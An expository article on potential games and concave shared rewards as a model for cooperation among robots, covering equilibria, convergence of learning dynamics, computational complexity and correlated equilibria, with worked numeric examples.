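# Potential Games with Concave Rewards as a Model of Cooperation among Robots and Other Agents

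## What is a potential game, and why is a team with one shared reward an example?

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which several decision-makers' results depend on one another's choices. In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, gives what each decision-maker gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists first studied the idea in the 1970s, on problems where many users compete for the same roads or other resources. Control engineers later used it to program groups of robots, sensors or vehicles to act together without a central controller. The simplest potential game is a team whose members all receive the same reward. If that reward is also smooth and concave, which roughly means that each extra unit of effort brings less than the one before, agents who each improve only their own action can reach the best result for the whole team.

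### Agents, actions and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions, with larger numbers being better. *Game theory, learning, and control systems* (Shamma, 2019) gives this definition for engineers, who often write "agent" for player and "reward" for utility. A joint action x lists one action for every agent, where xᵢ is agent i's action and x₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions.

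Suppose two agents must each choose a or b without consulting each other. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. This matching example will come up often.

An agent's best response is its best action given what the others are doing. Here the best response to a is a, and the best response to b is b. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. In symbols, x is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative action yᵢ,

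uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The matching example has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents choose a and one in which both choose b. Both agents would get a higher reward if they both chose a, but both choosing b is still an equilibrium because the definition only covers changes by one agent at a time. An agent that switches from b to a on its own lowers the reward from 1 to 0. The team optimum, the joint action with the highest shared reward, is for both agents to choose a.

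Economists and philosophers call this game Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, credit the game to Thomas Schelling and the name to Michael Bacharach, and report that virtually all people in experiments pick the better option. Best responses alone do not explain this, because each agent has a reason to choose a only if it expects the other to choose a, and the other is in the same position.

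### The potential

A game has an exact potential if there is one function P of the joint action such that, whenever one agent switches from xᵢ to yᵢ while the others stay where they are,

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = P(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The left side is the agent's own gain. On the right side, P has no subscript because the definition requires the same function for every agent.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) traces potential games back to Robert Rosenthal's work of 1973. Rosenthal studied what are now called congestion games, in which agents choose among resources and the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose two robots must each take corridor A or corridor B, and the cost is travel time. Corridor A takes 1 minute for a robot alone and 3 minutes each for two. Corridor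 B takes 2 minutes alone and 4 minutes each for two. To calculate the potential, take each corridor's time with one robot in it, add its time with two, and so on up to the number actually there, then sum over the corridors. With both robots in A, the potential is 1 + 3 = 4. If one of them moves to B, the potential becomes 1 + 2 = 3. It has dropped by 1, which matches the moving robot's own saving, since that robot's time falls from 3 minutes to 2. The team's total time falls by more, from 6 minutes to 3, because the robot that stayed in A also saves 2. So the change in the potential equals the mover's own saving, and the potential is in general a different function from the team's total.

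Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named potential games and gave their general definition in 1996. They also showed that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to one of Rosenthal's congestion games.

A potential game need not be a cooperative one, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. *Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Yildiz, 2024), uses a version in which two agents who cooperate receive 5 each, two who defect receive 1 each, and an agent who defects against a cooperator receives 6 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other agent does, switching to defection gains exactly 1. The number of defectors is therefore an exact potential, and its maximum is mutual defection, though both agents prefer mutual cooperation. Agents who climb a potential increase whatever it measures, so a designer who wants cooperation has to check what that is.

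A common looser definition is the weighted potential game, in which each agent i has a positive weight wᵢ. When agent i alone changes its action, its reward changes by wᵢ times the change in P. Yildiz writes the reward in the equivalent form uᵢ = wᵢP + dᵢ(x₋ᵢ), where dᵢ is any function of the other agents' actions. Agent i cannot influence dᵢ, so dᵢ does not affect which action is best for it. When actions are continuous and the functions are smooth, the condition becomes ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = wᵢ ∂P/∂xᵢ. If every weight is 1, P is an exact potential.

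Weights arise naturally when some robots matter more than others. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026) send a mixed team to explore dangerous ground and give each robot a value λᵢ. Robot i maximizes its own utility plus every teammate's utility multiplied by λⱼ/λᵢ. Suppose a cheap robot has value 1 and an expensive one has value 4. If a detour lowers the cheap robot's utility by 3 and raises the expensive one's by 1, the cheap robot's objective changes by −3 + 4 × 1 = 1, so it takes the detour. If a detour lowers the expensive robot's utility by 1 and raises the cheap one's by 3, the expensive robot's objective changes by −1 + 3/4 = −0.25, so it refuses. Both decisions follow the sum of all utilities weighted by value, which changes by +1 for the first detour and −1 for the second. The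 change in robot i's objective is the change in this sum multiplied by the weight wᵢ = 1/λᵢ, which is 1 for the cheap robot and 1/4 for the expensive one.

With an ordinal potential P, agent i gains from a switch exactly when P rises, but the sizes of the two changes may be unrelated. Yildiz gives an example by altering one number in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the second agent receives 2 when both defect. The number of defectors is still an ordinal potential, but the game no longer has an exact one. The UC Santa Barbara lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* test for an exact potential by going around a cycle of four joint actions, one agent switching at a time, and adding up the gains of whoever switches. The sum must be zero because an exact potential returns to its starting value. In the altered game the gains are +1, +2, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. Weights do not help,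 because a weight rescales all of an agent's gains by the same factor, and the second agent now gains 2 from defecting when the first defects but 1 when the first cooperates.

Some games have no potential, not even an ordinal one. In matching pennies, one agent wins if the two choices agree and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always gains by switching. These switches eventually lead back to the starting choices, so no function can increase with every switch.

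### One reward for the whole team

A common-reward game, in which every agent receives the same reward u, is a potential game because setting P = u makes the two sides of the definition of an exact potential identical. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls these "common-payoff" games, and Anagnostides and colleagues call them "identical-interest" games.

Conversely, a potential game can be seen as a shared-reward game in which each agent's reward is changed by an amount that does not depend on its own choice. Suppose the first agent in the matching example gets an extra 3 whenever the second chooses b. When both choose b, the first agent now gets 4 and the second gets 1. The first agent's comparison between a and b is unchanged, because it gets the bonus whichever it picks, so the equilibria are the same. The UC Santa Barbara notes do this to every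 entry of a larger game and conclude that a potential game is an identical-interest game "in disguise". The agents can still disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the altered matching game, the first agent would much prefer both to choose b, and the second would prefer both to choose a, though neither has any new reason to switch.

Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium. If x gives the highest shared reward among all joint actions, then u(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ u(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for any agent i and any yᵢ, since the right-hand side is the reward of just another joint action. The same argument with P in place of u shows that any maximum of an exact potential is an equilibrium, so every finite potential game has at least one. (That agents will find one by improving in turn is a separate claim, and it needs its own proof.)

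An equilibrium need not give the team its highest reward. In the matching example, both agents choosing b is an equilibrium, but it earns half of what the team could have earned. The lecture notes give a three-by-three game with a shared reward whose two equilibria are worth 9 and 4. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the better match in the matching example were worth 1,000, both agents choosing b would still be an equilibrium.

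### Sharing a load

In the second example, which is the load example from here on, the actions are amounts. N robots share a load of 10. Robot i gives an effort xᵢ anywhere between 0 and 10, and every robot receives

u(x) = −(Σxᵢ − 10)² − Σxᵢ².

The first term is the penalty for missing the target in either direction. The second is the penalty for effort, such as energy use. It grows with the square of each robot's effort, so two robots at 3 have a smaller total penalty than one robot at 6 (18 against 36).

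To find the optimum, let S be the total effort. The slope of u in robot i's own effort is −2(S − 10) − 2xᵢ, which is zero when xᵢ = 10 − S, so every robot's effort equals the shortfall. Summing over the N robots gives S = N(10 − S), so S = 10N/(N + 1) and xᵢ = 10/(N + 1). The reward is minus the sum of N + 1 equal squares, one for the shortfall and one for each robot, which comes to −100/(N + 1).

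| Robots | Effort of each | Total effort | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | −33.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −20 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −10 |

The team never quite delivers 10, because the last bit of effort costs more than it is worth.

Each robot's best response is to supply half of what the others leave undone, (10 − the others' total)/2, or nothing if the others already supply 10 or more. Two robots that give 5 each hit the target exactly and both receive −50, but this is not an equilibrium, because if one drops to 2.5, both receive −37.5. The equilibrium is about 3.33 each, since the best response to 3.33 is (10 − 3.33)/2 ≈ 3.33. The load example has no other equilibrium, whereas the matching example has both a good one and a bad one.

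### Concavity

The load example escapes bad equilibria because its reward is smooth and concave. Draw the graph of a function, pick two points on it and join them with a straight line. If the line never passes above the graph, whichever points one picks, the function is concave. A dome is concave, a bowl is not, and a flat slope just qualifies. In symbols, for any two points x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

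f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

In the load example with two robots, let x be the joint action (10, 0), in which the first robot does everything, and let y be (0, 10). Both joint actions give a reward of −100. Their midpoint, (5, 5), gives −50, which is above the average of −100. The inequality holds for every other pair because each term of u is minus the square of a linear expression.

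Concavity suits tasks with diminishing returns. If the second robot stays at 0 while the first raises its effort from 0 to 6 one unit at a time, the reward changes by 18, 14, 10, 6, 2 and then −2. Many real tasks are like this. For example, the tenth minute spent scanning a room generally turns up less than the first. But the reward for moving a crate is not concave if the crate moves only when the total push reaches 10. A push of 5 then earns nothing, whereas a concave reward would give at least half the full reward at that point.

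The two points in the definition are joint actions, so the function has to be concave in all the agents' actions together. This condition, joint concavity, is stronger than concavity in each agent's own action. Suppose two robots, each with an effort between 0 and 10, receive the product x₁x₂ as their shared reward. The reward is linear in either robot's own effort, and therefore concave in it. But it is 0 at (0, 0), 100 at (10, 10) and only 25 at (5, 5), which is below the endpoints' average of 50, so it is not jointly concave. And (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, since neither robot can raise the reward by acting alone. Butler and colleagues note the same problem in their exploration game. Unless the potential is jointly concave, an equilibrium is only guaranteed to be the best point each robot can reach by changing its own action.

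The matching example as it stands has no point between a and b, so the definition has nothing to work on there.

### Why engineers let the robots choose

Both examples are trivial for a central planner, which picks a for both agents, or computes 10/(N + 1), and tells each agent what to do. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that a common-payoff game is a single decision problem for a planner who chooses joint actions, but that this view leaves out which of several optimal joint actions each independent agent will pick. Treating the robots as players seems to create a difficulty that the planner does not have.

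The reasons for letting each agent make its own decisions are mostly practical. In a power grid or a large robot team, as Shamma describes them, no single actor has full information about the environment or full authority over the decisions. Butler and colleagues start from the observation that a team can often carry on after losing a member, whereas losing a lone robot may end the mission. A team that waits for orders from one machine loses some of that advantage. Limiting communication is another reason, and Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, describe the ideal as a control rule for each agent that depends on as little information as possible.

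The engineer builds the game here, and the robots have no interests of their own beforehand. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, split the job into choosing the components' incentives and choosing the rules by which they react to one another. A potential helps connect the two, since an engineer who knows which function the robots are climbing can study it instead of N separate ones. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (2009) applies this approach to the standard tasks of consensus, in which agents must come to agree on a value, and sensor coverage.

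*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson and Paccagnan, 2023) studies cases between one planner and N separate choosers, in which groups of up to k agents can change their actions together. The stable outcomes are the ordinary Nash equilibria when k = 1, and only the team optimum is stable when k equals the whole team. In the matching example, k = 2 is enough to rule out b, though it requires the two agents to talk.

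## Why do agents in a potential game settle down?

Agents in a finite potential game settle down because every improving move raises the same function, the potential, which has finitely many values and so cannot rise forever.

### The proof

Start the agents at any joint action and let them move one at a time. An agent moves only if it can raise its own reward, and any action that raises it is allowed, best response or not. Call the joint actions they pass through x⁰, x¹, x² and so on. Between one joint action and the next, a single agent has changed its action and gained by it. By the definition of an exact potential, P has risen by the same amount, so

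P(x⁰) < P(x¹) < P(x²) < …

No joint action can occur twice in this sequence, because the potential increases with every move. There are only finitely many joint actions, so the sequence must stop. It can stop only at a joint action where no agent has an improving move, which is by definition a Nash equilibrium.

The proof also limits the number of moves. If every improving move raises P by at least δ, there can be at most (max P − min P)/δ of them. The proof works for weighted and ordinal potentials too, since it requires only that each improving move raise P, and the agents can take their turns in any order.

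The argument requires each move to be a true improvement. An agent that switches between equally good actions leaves P unchanged and could keep switching forever. The game must also be finite, which the load example is not. With two robots that start at zero effort, best responses give efforts of 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and so on, which approach 3.33 but never reach it. If the robots make improving moves smaller than the best response, their efforts may not even converge to 3.33. For example, if the first robot raises its effort from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, always by half the previous step, each move helps but its effort never passes 2. Continuous actions therefore need rules about how far an agent moves.

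Settling in this way is unusual among games. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a result by Wiese and Heinrich on games with randomly drawn rewards: as the number of agents or actions grows, the fraction of games in which best responses reach an equilibrium goes to zero. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) uses a diagram with an arrow for every best response that a single agent could make. A game is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to its starting point, as is the case in potential games. In a weakly acyclic game, some paths may go in circles, but at least one path leads from every joint action to an equilibrium, so agents who take turns in random order will eventually follow such a path. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* builds robot tasks on both potential games and weakly acyclic games.

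### Which equilibrium they reach

The proof doesn't show how good the end point is. In the matching example, agents who both start on b stay there, at the worse of the two equilibria. If the first agent starts on a and the second on b, the outcome depends on who moves first. The second agent would switch to a, giving the team 2, while the first would switch to b, giving the team 1. Collevecchio and colleagues found that which agent moves first also effectively decides the equilibrium reached in much larger games with two agents and a randomly drawn potential.

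Agents managing air traffic can also settle down without solving their problem. In *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025), agents adjust their plans to relieve overloaded sectors of airspace. For one setting of the game's main parameter, the game has a potential, and agents stop changing their plans after finitely many best responses. For the other settings, the paper obtains the same guarantee by forbidding any move that would overload a sector that was previously within its limit. The equilibrium may still contain overloaded sectors.

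### When agents move at the same time

If the two agents in the matching example start mismatched and respond at the same time, the one on a switches to b and the one on b switches to a, so they are still mismatched. In the next round they swap back, and the cycle repeats. Each agent makes a best response to what it has just seen, but the team earns 0 forever. The proof fails here because an agent's gain equals the change in P only if the others stay where they are.

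Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, asked how common this is. They drew the potential of each joint action independently at random and let all agents respond at once in each round. For two agents with enough actions each, they proved that play almost always falls into a two-step cycle. With probability at least 99%, this takes no more than about 16 rounds.

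Two agents who move at the same time are in effect playing two separate turn-taking games. One consists of the first agent's action in round 1, the second agent's in round 2, the first agent's in round 3, and so on. Each action is a best response to the one before, so the sequence ends at an equilibrium, as ordinary turn-taking does. The remaining actions form the other game, which also ends at an equilibrium. If the two equilibria are the same, the agents settle. Otherwise they alternate forever between two joint actions, each combining one agent's action from one equilibrium with the other agent's action from the other. In the matching example, the two equilibria are both agents choosing a and both choosing b, and the agents alternate between the two mismatches.

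This splitting no longer works with three or more agents, because each responds to several others, and the outcome changes. In simulations of three-agent games with 50 actions each, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best responses usually settle at an equilibrium. The same happened in four-agent games. Play also settled in three-agent games whose rewards were highly correlated but not identical, and it did so within 100 rounds when the correlation was at least 0.9. A standard gradient-based learning method took roughly a thousand times as long and ended with only slightly higher rewards. No one has yet proved that simultaneous best responses usually settle with three or more agents.

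Those results describe games drawn at random, and a real task can have a structure that keeps agents from settling when they all move at once. Suppose a third robot joins the two-corridor example, and each extra robot in a corridor adds 2 minutes for everyone in it. With all three in A, each takes 5 minutes but would take 2 alone in B, so all three switch. In B, each takes 6 minutes but would take 1 alone in A, so they all switch back. If they moved one at a time, they would stop with two robots in A and one in B.

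Randomness breaks such cycles. If each agent in the matching example sits out a round with probability 1/2, exactly one of them moves in half of the rounds on average. A mismatch therefore lasts two rounds on average, after which the agents settle on a or b with equal probability.

### Log-linear learning

Randomness can also take agents out of a poor equilibrium if it sometimes makes them choose an action that is worse for the moment. The best-known rule of this kind is log-linear learning, also known as logit dynamics. In each round, one agent is picked at random and chooses action xᵢ with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)/τ), where uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is the reward it would get from xᵢ if the others kept their current actions, and τ is the noise level. When τ is very large, the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, and as τ approaches 0, its choice approaches a best response. *Mixing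 Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) points out that adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing, but multiplying them by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10.

In a game with an exact potential, the long-run share of time that the team spends in joint action x is proportional to exp(P(x)/τ). To see why, take two joint actions x and y that differ only in agent i's action. The probability of going from x to y in one round is

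(1/N) · exp(uᵢ(y)/τ) / D,

where D is the sum of exp(uᵢ/τ) over all of agent i's actions. The probability of going back has uᵢ(x) in place of uᵢ(y) and the same D, because the other agents' actions are the same in both cases. The first probability divided by the second is therefore exp((uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x))/τ), which equals exp((P(y) − P(x))/τ). If the team's time is divided in proportion to exp(P/τ), there is as much traffic from x to y as from y to x for every such pair, and the shares stay as they are. Since any joint action can be reached from any other, these are the only stable shares, and play approaches them from every starting point.

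In the matching example, P is the shared reward, so both-a has weight exp(2/τ), both-b has weight exp(1/τ), and each mismatch has weight 1. The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds a team takes to get from both-b to both-a.

| τ | Time at both-a | Time at both-b | Mean wait from both-b to both-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 9 rounds |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 18 rounds |
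| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 112 rounds |
| 0.125 | 99.97% | 0.03% | about 6,000 rounds |

Lower noise gives a better long-run result but a longer wait for it. At τ = 0.25, an agent at both-b has a 1.8% chance of switching to a on its turn, so a switch happens about once in 56 rounds. The next agent to move is equally likely to be the one that just switched, which almost always switches back, or its partner, which almost always switches to a as well. Reaching both-a therefore takes about two attempts, or 112 rounds. The wait would still be about 112 rounds if the reward for both-a were 1,000, because the first agent to leave b would still give up a reward of 1.

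Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, proved that this trade-off is general. They measured how long log-linear learning takes to get close to its long-run shares from any starting point. In the worst potential games, that time grows exponentially with 1/τ and with the largest difference in potential. They also found that it depends heavily on who interacts with whom, and proved that a ring settles much faster than a fully connected network. Suppose ten agents all start on b, and each adds up its rewards from playing the matching game with its neighbors. In a ring, the first agent to try a loses 2, but each of its neighbors then does better with a (2 against 1), so a can spread around the ring without any other agent taking a loss. If everyone is connected to everyone, the first agent to switch loses 9, the second 6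 and the third 3. The fourth breaks even, and only then do the others gain by switching.

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, gave the first bound on the waiting time that covers all finite potential games with at least four actions per agent. They set 1/τ according to ε and the size of the game, so that the expected potential comes within ε of its maximum. The number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with 1/ε but exponentially with the number of agents. They regard the exponential growth as unavoidable without further assumptions, because maximizing an arbitrary potential is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. If the agents are interchangeable, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

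The long-run formula also requires an exact potential. According to *Priority Coordination Games* (2026), if a game differs from a potential game by a small amount δ, the long-run shares differ from the formula by at most a multiple of δ/τ, where τ is the noise level. Lowering the noise to sharpen the agents' choice of equilibrium therefore weakens this guarantee.

A practical drawback of log-linear learning for robots is that an agent must know what reward it would have received from actions it did not take. Goto, Hatanaka and Fujita (2011), in *Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control*, designed a rule that uses only the rewards from an agent's last two actions and lets all agents move at once. A robot normally keeps its latest action if that action earned at least as much reward as the one before, and otherwise returns to the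 earlier one. Occasionally it tries a new action or keeps the worse one, and it is less likely to keep the worse one when the loss in reward is larger. The researchers proved that the team's joint action converges in probability to a maximum of the potential. They tested the rule on robots that had to spread out to cover an area, with obstacles placed to create poor equilibria. The robots still got close to the best arrangement, and they followed the region of interest when it moved.

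The proof relies on a schedule that reduces experimentation very slowly. Under this schedule, if three robots need at most four moves to get between any two positions, each robot still tries something new in about 63% of its decisions after 1,000 rounds.

### How long it can take

Even without noise, the finite improvement proof gives only a very weak bound on how long agents take to settle. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions, and the proof does not rule out that they pass through a large fraction of them before settling.

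Some games do have paths of that kind. Take a network in which every link has a weight and each agent chooses one of two sides. The shared reward is the total weight of the links whose ends are on different sides. Finding the division with the highest reward is called MAXCUT, and a Nash equilibrium is a division that no single agent can improve by changing sides. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) built common-reward games from MAXCUT in which best responses from some starting points take a number of steps exponential in the size of the game. They added two agents who can each choose d or e. If both choose e, the whole team receives a large reward, and otherwise the MAXCUT game continues. When both start on d, neither gains by switching alone, so the rest of the team may still need exponentially many steps. Agents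 who allow for a tiny chance that their teammates will choose an action by mistake reach an equilibrium of this game quickly, because each of the two added agents then does better by choosing e. In another class of games from the same paper, allowing for mistakes turns a short path into an exponentially long one.

A central computer could look for an equilibrium without following the agents' path, but nobody knows a method that is fast in general. The difficulty comes from the number of joint actions. A MAXCUT game with 30 agents takes at most 435 numbers to write down, one for each pair, but it has over a billion joint actions. Checking whether a given joint action is an equilibrium takes only 30 comparisons. The existence proof guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists, but the only method it gives for finding one is to keep improving. Computer scientists put problems like this, in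 which each improving step is easy to find but the number of steps may be huge, in a class called PLS. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that finding an equilibrium when agents choose routes through a congested network is as hard as any problem in the class.

Finding an equilibrium is still hard when agents may choose their actions by chance, even though there are more of these mixed equilibria. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is complete for CLS, the corresponding class for smooth functions. They treat this as strong evidence that no fast method exists. The result holds even when every agent has only two actions and every interaction is a common-reward game between two agents. Approximate equilibria are easier, and gradient methods find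 them in time that grows polynomially with the precision required.

Many games settle much faster than the worst case. If every robot chooses a single corridor, as in the corridor example, best responses settle in a polynomial number of steps however many robots there are. Swenson, Murray and Kar found that when agents shift gradually toward their best responses in continuous time, they converge exponentially fast in almost every potential game.

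The learning rule can also make agents slow to settle. In regret matching, an agent tracks how much more it would have earned in total by always playing each action. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed two-agent common-reward games, with about m actions per agent, in which this rule needs at least m^Ω(m) rounds to come near an equilibrium, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to m. The result holds whether the agents update together or in turn.

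The rewards in these games form a staircase that the agents have to climb one step at a time. While they are on the lower steps, the actions needed higher up would have earned nothing, so the totals for those actions become more and more negative. Agents don't play a new action until its total has recovered, which takes longer the more rounds have already passed. When each agent has 11 actions, the formula in the proof gives at least 638 million rounds. By contrast, agents who took turns making improving moves would stop after at most 20 moves, because the only rewards in that game are 0, 1/2 and the whole numbers up to 19.

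The problem goes away if agents reset every negative total to zero, so that negative totals can't accumulate. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if these agents update in turn, they get within ε of an equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/ε⁴. Under the original rule, average play still gets within ε of a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². This is a joint distribution of play that no agent would leave for one fixed action chosen in advance.

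## What does a concave reward add?

Improving moves can leave a team at a poor equilibrium, as when both agents in the matching example stay on b. A smooth, concave potential prevents this, because every Nash equilibrium then maximizes the potential.

### The theorem

The theorem has four conditions. The potential P must be jointly concave and smooth, meaning that it has a slope in every direction and its slopes change without jumps. Each agent's action set must be convex, so an agent who can choose an effort of 2 or 5 can also choose any effort in between. The actions open to one agent must not depend on what the others choose. Under these conditions, a joint action is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it maximizes P. In a common-reward game, P is the shared reward, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the team optima.

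*On the Role of a Market Maker in Networked Cournot Competition* (2017) gives the theorem in this form for weighted potential games. In 1962, Roy Radner proved a related result for teams with private information.

Half of the theorem holds in any potential game, since no agent can improve on a maximum of P by acting alone. To prove the other half, take a Nash equilibrium x and any other joint action y. Because agent i's action set is convex, the agent could move a small fraction t of the way from xᵢ to yᵢ. This cannot raise P, because x is an equilibrium. Dividing the change in P by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

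∇ᵢP(x) · (yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0,

where ∇ᵢP(x) is the slope of P in agent i's own action. The same inequality holds for every agent, and adding them all up gives

∇P(x) · (y − x) ≤ 0.

Because P is smooth, the left side is the slope of P when all the agents start moving toward y together. To a first approximation, therefore, a small joint move toward y does not increase P.

Concavity extends this to large moves. The definition of concavity, rearranged, is

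[P(x + t(y − x)) − P(x)] / t ≥ P(y) − P(x).

As t shrinks to zero, the left side becomes ∇P(x) · (y − x), which is at most 0. So P(y) ≤ P(x), and since y can be any joint action, x maximizes P. The argument also covers ordinal potentials, because it assumes only that no agent can raise P from x on its own.

The theorem still holds when a single agent's actions are limited. In the load example with two robots, suppose that the first can give at most 2. The second robot's best response is 4. At (2, 4), the slope of the reward is 4 in the first robot's effort and 0 in the second's. The first robot is at its limit and can only reduce its effort, so no allowed joint move has a positive slope. By the theorem, the highest reward this team can get is −36, at (2, 4).

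The theorem concerns the potential, which need not measure how well the group does. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who each report a number and want the average of the reports to land near their own target. Suppose two reviewers score a paper between 0 and 1, with targets of 0.6 and 0.9. At the only equilibrium, the first reports 0.2 and the second reports 1, so the average is 0.6. This maximizes the potential, but the average exactly matches the first reviewer's target and misses the second's by 0.3. If each reviewer's loss is the squared distance from the target, the total loss is 0.09, and an average of 0.75 would halve it. In a common-reward game, the point that maximizes the potential is also best for the group.

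### How many equilibria there are

If P is strictly concave, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph runs strictly below the graph, there is at most one equilibrium. If there were two, both would be maxima, and P would be higher halfway between them. If P is concave but not strictly so, any point between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A game that satisfies the theorem's conditions therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, provided that P has a maximum, which it always does if the action sets are closed and bounded.

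Without its effort penalty, the load example has infinitely many equilibria. Two robots with the reward −(x₁ + x₂ − 10)² can reach the maximum of 0 with efforts of 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or any other pair that adds up to 10. Adding even a very small effort penalty leaves only one equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared efforts, each robot contributes about 4.98, and the total falls about 0.05 short of 10.

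In *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026) use such a term to single out one equilibrium. They show that the result is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error at most proportional to the term's weight.

### When a mediator recommends actions

Agents can also coordinate through a mediator, which draws a joint action at random from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from the mediator's recommendations. In the matching example, a mediator could flip a coin to choose between both-a and both-b, which would give the team 1.5 on average.

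In many games, a mediator can bring about correlated equilibria that are not mixtures of Nash equilibria. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala note in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (2023) that this happens even in some two-player zero-sum games. But Abraham Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that if the potential is smooth and concave, the action sets are convex and the rewards are bounded, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint actions that maximize the potential, all of which are Nash equilibria. If the potential is also strictly concave and the action sets are closed and bounded, there is only one correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator always recommends the joint action that maximizes the potential.

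The proof is similar to the one above. Let x* be a maximum of P. Whenever the mediator recommends xᵢ, agent i could move a small fraction of the way from xᵢ toward x*ᵢ, its part of x*. In a correlated equilibrium this does not raise the agent's average reward, so the average of ∇ᵢP(x) · (x*ᵢ − xᵢ) over the mediator's draws is at most 0. Summing over the agents and applying concavity as before shows that the average of P(x*) − P(x) is also at most 0. Since x* is a maximum, P(x*) − P(x) is never negative, so it must be 0 for essentially every joint action the mediator draws.

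In a team with a smooth concave reward, then, a mediator cannot improve on the outcome the agents reach by themselves or hold them at a worse one. Both are possible in the matching example, where the mediator's coin gives a higher reward than both-b and a lower one than both-a. The theorem does not extend to coarse correlated equilibria. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) shows that these can give agents more than the Nash equilibrium in some games with concave potentials.

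### Concave only in each agent's own action

Suppose two agents choose x and y between −1 and 1 and share the reward

−(x² + y²)/2 + 2xy.

This function is concave in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed. The first agent's best response is 2y, or the nearest limit if 2y is out of range, and the second agent's is 2x, limited in the same way. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium worth 0, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equilibria worth 1.

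Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so the first part of the proof holds, but the last step fails. When the agents move together, with x = y = s, the reward is s², which curves upward, so (0, 0) is the lowest point on the diagonal. The equilibrium is also unstable. If the agents start at (0.1, 0.1) and take turns, the first moves to 0.2, the second to 0.4, the first to 0.8, and then both go to 1.

The reward fails to be jointly concave because each agent's effort raises the marginal return on the other's effort by more than it lowers the marginal return on its own. If the last term is cxy instead of 2xy, the reward is jointly concave only when c is from −1 to 1. At c = 1 it equals −(x − y)²/2, and every joint action with x = y is optimal. The condition becomes stricter as the team grows. If the reward for N agents is −Σxᵢ²/2 plus cxᵢxⱼ for every pair, a positive c can be at most 1/(N − 1), which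 is 1/9 for ten agents.

An engineer might try to fix the original reward by adding a penalty on effort, −k(x² + y²)/2. Any k above 1 makes the reward strictly concave, but it also removes the two good equilibria and leaves only the bad one, (0, 0).

Some texts use the weaker definition of a concave potential. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) calls a potential game concave if its potential is "concave in each component", and then gives Neyman's result, which needs joint concavity. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two conditions for games in general. Its condition on all the agents together is monotonicity, which in a game with an exact potential is the same as joint concavity of the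 potential.

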